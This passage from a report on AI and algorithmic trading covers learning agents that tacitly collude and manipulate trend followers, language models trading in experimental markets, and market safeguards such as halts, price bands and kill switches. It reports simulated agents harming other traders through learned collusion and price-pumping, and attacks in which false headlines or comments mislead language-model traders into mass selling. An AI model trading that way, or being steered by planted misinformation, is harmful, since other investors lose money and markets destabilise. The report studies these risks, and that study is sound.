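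In the second experiment, the fastest robots also traded with each other more often than expected by chance, as did the people. Chance alone would make half of all trades between two robots or two people. The share was significantly higher when the robots acted every 0.1 seconds, but not when they acted every 1 or 10 seconds. Cartlidge and Cliff see this as tentative support for Johnson and colleagues' theory that markets behave differently at speeds people cannot match. A simpler explanation is that a fast robot takes a good offer before a person can. The experiment could not test whether this leads to crashes, because its strict limits on who could buy or sell ruled out sudden price swings.

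Robots that work as intended can still cost the people they trade with money. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) added arbitrage robots to markets of human traders and found that prices became more accurate, but the robots profited at the humans' expense. The total cost was modest, never more than 30% of the expected value of one person's starting holdings. The same problem arose in the Nasdaq study of price accuracy.

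## Experiments with trading agents that learn or use language models

In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote each program's trading rules, so they could trace any harm back to a rule. They can't do this when a program learns its strategy or a language model produces one by reasoning. A program that has learned to trade in ways that harm everyone else may contain no faulty line of code and may be earning exactly the profit its owner asked for.

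Experiments with trading agents that learn or use language models seem to contradict one another. In some, the agents collude, in others they follow the crowd less than people do, and in others they all make the same mistake at once.

### Two programs that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two speculators learn an asset's true value before anyone else. Some of the other traders buy and sell at random, while others ignore the news and buy whenever the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and the random traders, but not who sent them.

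The speculators earn the most if they limit how much they trade. Suppose good news makes the asset worth $12 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| Units bought | Price rise | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |

Both speculators prefer the first row to the last, but each earns more by buying 4 than by buying 3, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leads to the last row. Restraint can last only if buying 4 leads to losses later. If the first speculator buys 4 and the second responds by buying 4 for the next two periods, the first gains $2 now but loses $2 in each of those periods, for a net loss of $2.

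Dou and colleagues gave each speculator its own Q-learning program, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order it could place in every situation. The situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

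With α at 0.01, the latest result makes up 1% of the new estimate. With ρ at 0.95, money earned one period later counts for 5% less. At first the program often places random orders to explore, but over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate. With 15 order sizes, 10 asset values and 31 price levels, the table has 4,650 entries. No entry refers to a rival, and the programs cannot communicate. The programs still learned, in two different ways, to earn more than traders who compete with each other would.

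When there is little random trading, the previous price shows fairly accurately whether the other program held back. Large orders look profitable early on, while the rival is still trading at random. Once both programs place large orders, profits fall to the competitive level, and so do the profit estimates. Occasional experiments then show that smaller orders earn more after periods when the price moved only moderately in response to news. Both programs start placing smaller orders after such periods, which keeps price moves moderate and sustains the pattern. After a large price move, the table still has the highest profit estimates for large orders, and both programs trade aggressively for a while. This works as a punishment for cheating, although nobody programmed it. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

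When random trading is heavy, the programs can't tell from the price what their rival did, so they cannot learn to punish. Their profits come instead from a bias in learning. A large purchase sometimes coincides with random buying, which pushes the price above the asset's value and causes a big loss. The program lowers its estimate for large orders and rarely tries them again, so it doesn't find out that it was unlucky. Good luck distorts the estimates too, but the program repeats orders that seem to do well, and later results correct the error. Luck affects large orders the most, so both programs gradually abandon them. Dou and colleagues call the punishment route "artificial intelligence" and the biased-learning route "artificial stupidity".

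### What the collusion costs other traders

Both routes make prices less informative. In the example, news worth $12 moves the price by $6 instead of $8. Both also reduce liquidity. When there is little random trading, a small order from a speculator now signals as much news as a larger one did before, so the market maker in the simulation learns to move the price further for each unit. This makes trading more expensive for everyone. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that programs using price triggers made their extra profit mainly from the investors who ignore news, while programs with a learning bias made it mainly from the random traders.

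Reducing the amount of random trading strengthens collusion through price triggers but weakens collusion through biased learning. Adding more speculators weakens both. Goldstein (2026) reported in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs colluded when random trading was light or heavy, but not in between.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and the economists say there was none. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and "collusion" describes the learning bias especially badly, since neither program threatens or rewards the other. Other traders lose money whatever the conduct is called, but the word matters in law because competition authorities look for communication or intent, and these programs have neither.

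The simulated programs learned very slowly. Dou and colleagues waited until no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US trading hours, that would take between 3 and about 8,500 years. Firms can train programs much faster in simulated markets, as some hedge funds do. But a program that has learned to hold back against one rival in a simulator may not do so against a program trained by another firm. The speculators in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it.

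The researchers also let the programs choose how quickly to forget old results, which affects how accurately they learn. The programs settled on a less accurate way of learning than was available. Either program could have gained by switching to a more accurate one alone, but if both switched, most of the extra profit would disappear. HFT firms face a similar choice over speed, and the evidence from London and Sweden suggests they usually upgrade.

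Learning traders can sometimes make prices more accurate. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) compared simulated traders who accounted for their own effect on the price with traders who ignored it. The first group made prices less accurate when information was cheap, but more accurate when it was expensive.

### Programs that plan ahead

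A basic Q-learning program reacts to what has worked before. A follow-up paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies programs that can also anticipate how their trades will change the market. The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but can take only limited positions.

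Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The planning programs buy together and keep buying after the price passes 110. Trend followers join in and push the price to, say, 118. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to 110. Trend followers who bought above 110 lose the difference.

According to Goldstein, the programs learned to coordinate the scheme without communicating, and the basic Q-learning programs behaved differently. The result is more worrying for stability than that of the first study, in which collusion made prices respond too little to news. The scheme would also be hard to prosecute as spoofing, because all the orders are meant to be executed. But it needs enough trend followers to sell to and arbitrageurs too constrained to stop it. The simulation assumes both, so it can't show how often these conditions occur in real markets.

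### The same bias in an investor run

Learning from bad luck can also hurt the programs themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors who must decide whether to withdraw early from a mutual fund. Withdrawals reduce what is left for those who stay. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are bad enough and stay if they are good enough. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

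Q-learning investors often all withdrew from sound funds when there was some risk of default. Suppose staying in a fund pays $1.30 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, an average of $1.17, while leaving always pays $1. A program that gives each new result a weight of 10% starts with the correct estimate of $1.17 for staying. Two defaults in a row lower the estimate to $1.05 and then $0.95. Leaving now looks better, so the program usually leaves and rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well.

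This is much like the bias that made Dou and colleagues' speculators richer. A speculator that avoids large orders leaves more profit for its rival, but an investor who leaves the fund makes staying less attractive to the others. So one can't tell from the algorithm alone whether coordination will help or harm the programs.

Anand and colleagues ran the same experiment with language models, which never withdrew from a strong fund. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. The models agreed more when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's condition, because the estimate gave each model a basis for predicting what the others would conclude. *Ex Machina*, the full working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports that similar private estimates led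 some of the Q-learning investors to keep withdrawing when it would have been better for all of them to stay.

Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to the design of the agents, but the agents also had different information. The language models could read a description of the problem and work out the average payoff, while the Q-learning programs had to learn it from their own gains and losses. Real investors rarely know the probability of a default, so language models might look less steady if they also had to estimate it.

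### Whether language models follow the crowd

Following the crowd can be rational. Suppose a share is equally likely to have a high or a low value, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get hints that the value is high, and buy. The third gets a hint that it is low. Together, the three hints make a high value 70% likely, so if the price hasn't yet risen, she should buy as well. A fourth trader with a low hint should do the same, even though he learns nothing from the third purchase. Everyone may then keep buying because of the first two hints, which could both be wrong.

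Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models on a more elaborate version of this problem. They repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 financial professionals, this time with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
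| Decisions that ignored it because of earlier trades | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models ignored their private information, they traded against the trend. This suggests they might produce fewer bubbles than people. But Hansen and Lee also found that the models relied too much on their private information and sometimes missed a profit by ignoring what others' trades revealed. When the instructions explained how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often where it was profitable, though still not readily. Firms that use such models for trading would probably give them similar guidance or training, so the experiment with these instructions may better show how the models would trade in practice.

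Small changes in wording also mattered. The models did well when a green signal meant the share was probably worth a lot and a red one meant it was probably worth little. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, very few responses were rational, although the information was the same.

### Fifteen models in one laboratory market

The first markets with several language models also looked calm. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models kept prices near the asset's underlying value in an experiment where people reliably produce bubbles and crashes. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not fully rational, but their strategies varied less than people's.

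Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and obtained a much wider range of results. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays 3 per period on average and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The price depends on the forecasts:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's value, the price is 60. If the last price was 100 and everyone expects 120 next, the price becomes 117, which makes the rising trend look real. The formula pulls the price slightly back towards 60, but optimistic forecasts can easily overcome this. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

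Some weaker models produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were still not rational. Some of the most advanced models settled on a price of 60, and others created bubbles like those in human experiments. In markets with a mixture of models, the same set-up could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that create bubbles on their own.

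The advanced models did not reliably stabilise these markets, because they adapted to the other agents. Alone, they forecast a price near 60, but among trend followers they began to follow trends too. This was sensible, because agents were paid for accurate forecasts and earned nothing if they were off by more than 7, so forecasting 60 while the price was 200 would have earned nothing. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, seemed to take the other agents' reasoning into account, which raised its earnings and made prices more volatile.

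Professional investors can face a similar incentive if clients judge them on short-term results. But in a real market, someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sometimes bet against it and push the price down. The agents could only submit forecasts, so the experiment leaves out one force that might end a bubble.

In another setting, more capable models also did not necessarily produce a better market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had models trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices. Groups of people usually find the efficient price in such auctions. The smallest of the three models tested came closest to that price.

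### Better models that make the same mistake

Agents can move a market together without watching one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between the share's price and its value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across the models.

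If each of N agents has a leftover response with variance s², and the average correlation between agents is r, the variance of their average response is

(1 − r) × s²/N + r × s².

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated s² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so r was about 0.5. At that level of correlation, a hundred agents cancel out one another's errors only about as well as two independent agents would.

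The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. If this holds, a regulator could not rely on having firms use different suppliers to reduce the risk. The evidence is thin, however. The seven models make only 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The situations also differed in price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and the researchers did not remove the effects of these differences from the responses. Two capable models' responses might correlate partly because both models used this information sensibly.

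Ross and colleagues then put three language models into a simulated market, one at a time, alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the stock's value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. The most capable of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrected prices least well because it traded most cautiously.

In another version of the market, every agent read eight comments in each round claiming that the official estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value has just jumped from 100 to 120 and the price is still near 100. An agent that believes the comments concludes that the share is worth less than 100 and sells when it should buy. When all traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right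 direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

This shows how shared misinformation can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it doesn't show that language models are more gullible than people. The experiment included no human traders, and the random traders used for comparison could not read the comments. The comments were also unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the models may just have been following instructions.

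In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that an attacker could use a single false headline to make many language-model agents sell at once and crash a simulated market. Agents could also do damage without being attacked. In a simulated crash about the size of the one in May 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model removed both effects in the simulation.

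### Why the results do not contradict each other

These experiments all involve agents acting alike, but for different reasons.

| Mechanism | Why the agents act alike | What weakened it in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Each follows earlier trades instead of its own information | Language models' strong reliance on private information |
| Collusion | Each has learned to hold back, through punishment or biased learning | More competing speculators |
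| Runs and bubbles | Each does best by doing what it expects the others to do | For bubbles, enough agents that forecast the underlying value |
| Shared errors | Each responds to the same data, or was trained in a similar way | Accurate information |

A model that resists herding can therefore still make the same errors as other agents. Hansen and Lee's agents did well because they trusted their own information, which differed from agent to agent. In the market with false comments, all the agents had the same information, so trusting it made them fail together. More imitation might not have helped, since the others were wrong too.

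The remedies for collusion and shared errors differ for the same reason. Adding competitors weakens collusion but does little to reduce shared errors if the newcomers read the same news. Private estimates helped the language models in the mutual fund coordinate, but did not help the Q-learning investors do so. Mixing different models might reduce some shared errors, but Saxena and colleagues found that mixed markets could be very unpredictable.

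### How far simulated markets reach

Goldstein argues that such experiments should predict real behaviour better than laboratory studies of people, because a program has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This is largely true of Q-learning programs, but what they learn depends on the profits they make, and in these studies the researchers decided how prices respond to orders and who else trades. Language models raise a further problem because their training data may have included descriptions of the original human experiments. Anand and colleagues think that memorised answers can't explain their results, since different models produced different outcomes exactly where theory allows two.

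The simulated markets also leave out much of what mattered in real crashes. Most have a single asset, and a formula or market maker always supplies a price, so buyers can't disappear as they did in May 2010. Some agents only submit forecasts or decide whether to withdraw. The studies are therefore more useful for showing how agents could come to act together than for predicting how large a fall would follow.

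Central banks are building a shared environment for testing language models as portfolio managers. *Project Logos* (2026), a BIS collaboration with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, will compare the models in a simulated market with managers that follow fixed rules. The project aims to show how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 BIS listed it as ongoing and had no results to report.

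A realistic simulation would still need checking against actual trades, but Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Even account records like those from the E-mini don't show whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning program chose an order, so an economist who found traders holding back in a real market could not tell whether programs had learned this behavior.

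## Trading halts, order limits and kill switches: rules and evidence

Most controls on automated trading work even if no one knows why a program sent an order. A limit on order size blocks an order that is ten times too large whether a typing error, a bug or a learned strategy produced it. Such controls can act inside the trading firm, at the broker that connects it to the market, at an exchange, or across all exchanges.

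### Limits inside the firm

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and a technical standard called RTS 6 require five pre-trade controls on orders from algorithms. Three of them block an order if its price is too far from the market price, its value is too large, or it is for too many units. The other two limit how many messages a firm sends and how often a strategy can repeat.

In February 2026 ESMA published non-binding guidance on how supervisors should apply these rules. It grew out of a review that followed the brief crash in Nordic shares in May 2022, on the day of Citigroup's $444 billion typing error. The review found that most firms had the required controls, but set them up in different ways and not always robustly.

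ESMA counts a limit as a hard block only if traders cannot override it, even by splitting the order into smaller ones. Soft blocks are warnings at lower thresholds, and ESMA recommends that overriding one take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. That would stop a trader from dismissing hundreds of warnings with a click, as happened at Citigroup. It might not help a trader who typed the right number into the wrong box, because they could make the same mistake when re-entering the order.

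Limits must apply both to a large order and to the pieces an execution algorithm cuts it into. ESMA also expects firms to keep a running total of the pieces, so that a program stuck in a loop stops once it has traded the original amount. Knight's router lacked this check. Firms must test an algorithm before using it and after any material change, and their systems must handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Both the trader and an independent risk team must watch the algorithm in real time. The head of the trader's desk does not count as independent.

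The main weakness of these rules is that each firm sets its own limits, partly according to how much risk it is willing to take. A large bank can survive an order that would badly disrupt the market, so a limit that suits the bank may be too loose to protect everyone else. ESMA asks firms to consider how liquid a security is, and considers it good practice to measure the price impact of orders during the day and adjust the limits.

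ESMA says some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often without human involvement. It wants firms to take this into account when they set their limits, and supervisors to check that firms' annual reviews of their algorithms cover AI. Order limits would probably restrain a learning program that suddenly trades far too much, but they wouldn't restrain the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations, which harmed other traders by placing smaller orders than usual.

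### Checks at the broker

The main US rule is the market access rule (rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, including those customers send directly through the broker's connection. Brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Before the rule, some customers could trade under a broker's name without passing through any of the broker's checks.

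European brokers have a similar duty. Their checks must be separate from the customer's own, and only the broker may change the settings. If the customer is not an EU investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

A broker's checks are a useful addition to a trading firm's own because a mistake that disables the firm's limits is unlikely to disable the broker's. But each broker sees only the orders that pass through it. A firm with a $20 million limit at each of five brokers can build a $100 million position without breaching any limit.

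### Price bands for single shares

US exchanges introduced price bands in response to the crash of May 2010, when some shares traded for a cent. A committee of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator runs this "limit up-limit down" (LULD) system and describes it in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Each share's reference price is the average price of its trades over the past five minutes. Shares of large companies can trade up to 5% above or below it, and most others up to 10%. The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for many shares near the end of the day.

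If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Unless buyers take that offer or the seller cancels it within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The bands limit the speed of a fall more than its total size. A share that drops steadily by 1% a minute can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without ever reaching the lower band, because its average price over the past five minutes is only about 2.5% above the latest price.

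In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, up from 75,217 and 8,787 in 2024. That is roughly one pause per security per year. Only one limit state in nine led to a pause, so 15 seconds was usually enough for somebody to trade or cancel. The LULD Plan committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, and it made no substantive rule changes in 2025. But we can't tell from these counts whether pauses help, because we don't know what prices would have done without them.

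A larger change is due on 6 December 2026, when five US exchanges plan to start trading overnight, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower band is 20% below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $54, the bands are $40 and $64.80.

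Trading does not pause when a share's price reaches an overnight band. The exchange that lists the share can halt trading, but it then can't resume until the overnight session ends. The SEC accepted this partly because more buyers and sellers are likely to be present by then. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026), a guide for listed companies, reports that the exchanges generally accept only limit orders overnight, which also protects careless sellers. The bands alone offer little protection in a thin market. They would have allowed every trade in the thin-book example, where a seller received 9% less than the best bid had indicated. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading before proposing permanent rules.

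### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that equivalent limits apply to share index futures in Chicago, so traders cannot move there instead.

The thresholds for market-wide trading halts have changed several times since 1988, when they were introduced. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), the relevant threshold in May 2010 was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell 9.2%, so the market stayed open. Many people thought afterwards that a halt would have been better, and the first threshold came down to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

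The best argument for a halt is that sellers can arrive faster than buyers. In Huang and Wang's theory, a price collapses because too few buyers are present, and a halt gives more of them time to notice the low price and find money to invest. A halt also gives traders time to check whether a price is real. Something like this seems to have happened during the five-second pause in May 2010.

Halts may also interrupt a run, in which investors sell only because they expect others to sell, and the price can spiral downwards as deposits do in a bank run. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe circuit breakers as the standard tool against such spirals, but one that economists still understand poorly.

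### Why traders may sell before a halt

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed how a halt can cause the selling it is meant to stop. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. The model includes no panic or shortage of buyers.

Suppose a market has 100 shares. Optimists own 90% of all wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists own 10% and value it at $98. The price is the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, or $99.80. The optimists hold all 100 shares, 10 of which they bought with money borrowed from the pessimists.

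Now suppose the market is about to close for the rest of the day. An investor with borrowed money can normally sell as soon as prices start to fall, but once the market closes she is stuck and could lose everything. The optimists therefore want to repay their loans before the close, which means selling 10 shares. Only the pessimists, who hold a tenth of the wealth, can buy them, and they will pay no more than $98, so that becomes the market price.

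As the price nears the threshold, investors become less willing to hold shares that they may soon have to sell to pessimists, so each piece of bad news lowers the price more than it otherwise would. If volatility is normally about 3% a day, it can reach about 6% near the threshold. The circuit breaker thus makes the price more likely to reach the threshold, which traders call the magnet effect.

The effect is larger when there are fewer pessimists. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at $99 and fall by $1 instead of $1.80. Chen and colleagues also warn regulators against choosing a threshold from past data. Prices from years without a circuit breaker contain no magnet effect, so they understate how often the market will hit the threshold.

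The model doesn't show that halts are harmful overall, because by design it leaves out the missing buyers and poor information that halts are supposed to remedy. Halts in the model also last for the rest of the day, and an investor who fears being stuck for only five minutes has much less reason to sell early. Even with those problems left out, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found in the published version that a circuit breaker harms investors when they trade mainly to share risk, but can help them when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

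They also tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But a 5% fall in a day usually follows alarming news, which would make the market volatile even without a circuit breaker.

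### China's four-day experiment

After a turbulent 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It did so again on 7 January, when trading ended half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

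Something similar had happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds there were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow Jones index. In percentage terms, these were almost the same as the thresholds China later chose.

| | First threshold | Second threshold | Further fall between them | Time from reopening to second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% | 24 minutes |
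| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | About 3 minutes |
| US, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% | 13% | 6.5% | Not reached |

In the first three cases, traders who returned from the halt knew that another small fall would stop trading until the next day. Anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do so at once, even if their shares had hardly fallen, because the halt would apply to the whole market. In March 2020 the second threshold was further away, and reaching it would have meant only another 15-minute halt.

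This pattern fits the magnet effect, but the cases are few and the bad news was real. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* mentions weak Chinese manufacturing data on 4 January, and the index might have fallen by 7% anyway. Chinese shares are also more volatile than American ones, so even without a magnet effect, ordinary bad news would push the index to a 5% threshold more often there. The magnet effect does explain better than bad news alone why prices fell so quickly after a break that should have calmed traders. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied two classes of Chinese shares in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and also judged the circuit breakers negatively.

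### What happened after the halts of March 2020

US shares hit the 7% threshold four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed trading records to compare how trading in different shares changed around the halts. Just after trading resumed, volatility and quoted spreads were higher, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concluded that, on balance, the halts helped stabilise the market.

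This is some of the best evidence that halts bring buyers back, though the buyers faced worse prices at first. It doesn't show that the halts were necessary. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as prices neared the threshold, and thinks it would probably have coped without a halt. Angel, a critic quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER*, objected to halting a market that has just opened sharply lower, because traders have had all night to think and the opening auction has already brought buyers and sellers together.

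Both objections suggest a different kind of trigger. Vereckey reports that Chen advises looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found in a model that a halt triggered by volatility creates a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level. The May 2010 pause had this kind of trigger, since it depended on how far the next trade would move the price. Traders could see that the order book was thin, but there was no fixed price level at which trading would stop.

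### 24 August 2015: when only part of the market stops

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a worldwide sell-off over fears about China's economy, US exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange.

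A market maker in an ETF estimates the fund's value from the prices of the shares the fund holds. If someone sells the fund for less than that, the market maker buys it and sells the underlying shares. Both the estimate and the trade require the underlying shares to be trading, and that morning many weren't. The New York Stock Exchange still opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Without current share prices, a cautious market maker offers less for the fund or stops quoting, and a wave of sell orders then pushes the fund's price into its lower band.

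The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that prices diverged among three ETFs that track the S&P 500. SPY and VOO followed index futures fairly closely, with spreads about six times as wide as usual. IVV strayed far from its futures price and was halted twice, and between the halts its spread exceeded 250 times the normal level. A halt in an ETF also stops trading in its options, so investors who had used those options as insurance could not adjust them during the halts. Even outside the halts, options on the affected funds went longer without firm quotes.

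The pauses also slowed the recovery, according to The TRADE. The exchange NYSE Arca held an auction before restarting trading, but limited how far the price could move from its last level. Suppose a fund worth $95 has fallen to $70 and each auction can raise its price by at most 5%. If every auction leads to another pause, the fund needs seven auctions and more than half an hour to get back to $95. In a sample of 462 ETFs, 90 had at least one halt, 50 had more than four, and one had 11.

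The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued that the halts had worked and blamed uncoordinated reopenings. It had an interest in defending the industry's products, but the auction results support its argument. Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, said in testimony summarised in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions. Trading therefore sometimes resumed without the buyers that the halt was meant to bring back. US exchanges have since adopted a common reopening procedure that widens the permitted price range if orders remain unmatched.

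The halts caused some of the disorder but were also partly a result of it. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the halts followed a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of liquidity. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt.

The market-wide circuit breaker, which would have halted all trading at once, did not trigger. SPY fell by as much as 7.8% and the shares it held by 8%, but the official index, on which the circuit breaker is based, fell only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a reprint of the SEC staff's summary, explains that the index used closing prices from Friday, three days earlier, for New York shares that had not yet opened.

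### Kill switches and open positions

A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it sending more. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue at once. ESMA also describes narrower steps, such as stopping an algorithm in one security or for one client. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. This matters if the supplier's staff are the only people who understand a learned strategy.

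There is very little public evidence on how well kill switches work. Firms don't normally announce that they have used one, and a switch that works in time may have no visible effect on prices. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often switches fail, or how often firms use them without good reason.

Stopping a program also leaves the firm with whatever the program has already bought or sold. Suppose a market maker has bought $10 million of shares from investors and is selling the same amount of index futures as protection, but the kill switch is activated when the program has sold only $5 million of futures. If prices then fall by 4%, the firm loses $400,000 on the shares and gains only $200,000 on the futures. If the program had finished selling the futures, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

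A less drastic design would block orders that enlarge a position but allow those that reduce it. This works only if the control has an accurate record of the firm's position. Knight's systems had conflicting records of which orders were complete, and a control that relied on the wrong one could have made the problem worse. It would be safer to keep a separate position record and have a person or simple program that can take over and sell the remaining positions, though selling too fast would recreate the problem of a thin order book.

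The risk to other traders is greatest when many firms stop together, as they did in May 2010 and when sterling fell in 2016. More sensitive kill switches could therefore make the market less stable, even if they made every firm safer. Restart rules also matter because they affect how long buyers stay away. ESMA expects firms to record how often their pre-trade controls trigger. If regulators collected similar records for kill switches, with exact times, they could find out how often firms' switches go off together.

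## Making speed pay less: batch auctions, delays and fees

Batch auctions, deliberate delays and charges on messages or trades make a lead of a few microseconds less profitable, so firms have less reason to race. This works without anyone having to detect bad behaviour. Trading halts, kill switches and order limits don't prevent sniping, because a sniper's order looks like any other. Halts and kill switches act once something has gone wrong, and order limits catch orders that look like mistakes.

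### How a batch auction works

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at a single price. Budish and colleagues suggested an interval of a tenth of a second. Traders can't see each other's orders during the interval. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and sell at each price, and picks the price where the two totals match.

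Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at 10.02 when news raises the value of each share to 10.10. In a continuous market, the first firm to react buys them at 10.02 and makes 8 cents per share. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer, which is plenty of time for a program. But suppose it fails to withdraw, and three firms each try to buy the 100 shares.

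| Firm | Order arrives after | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 microseconds | 10.05 |
| B | 30 microseconds | 10.08 |
| C | 900 microseconds | 10.09 |

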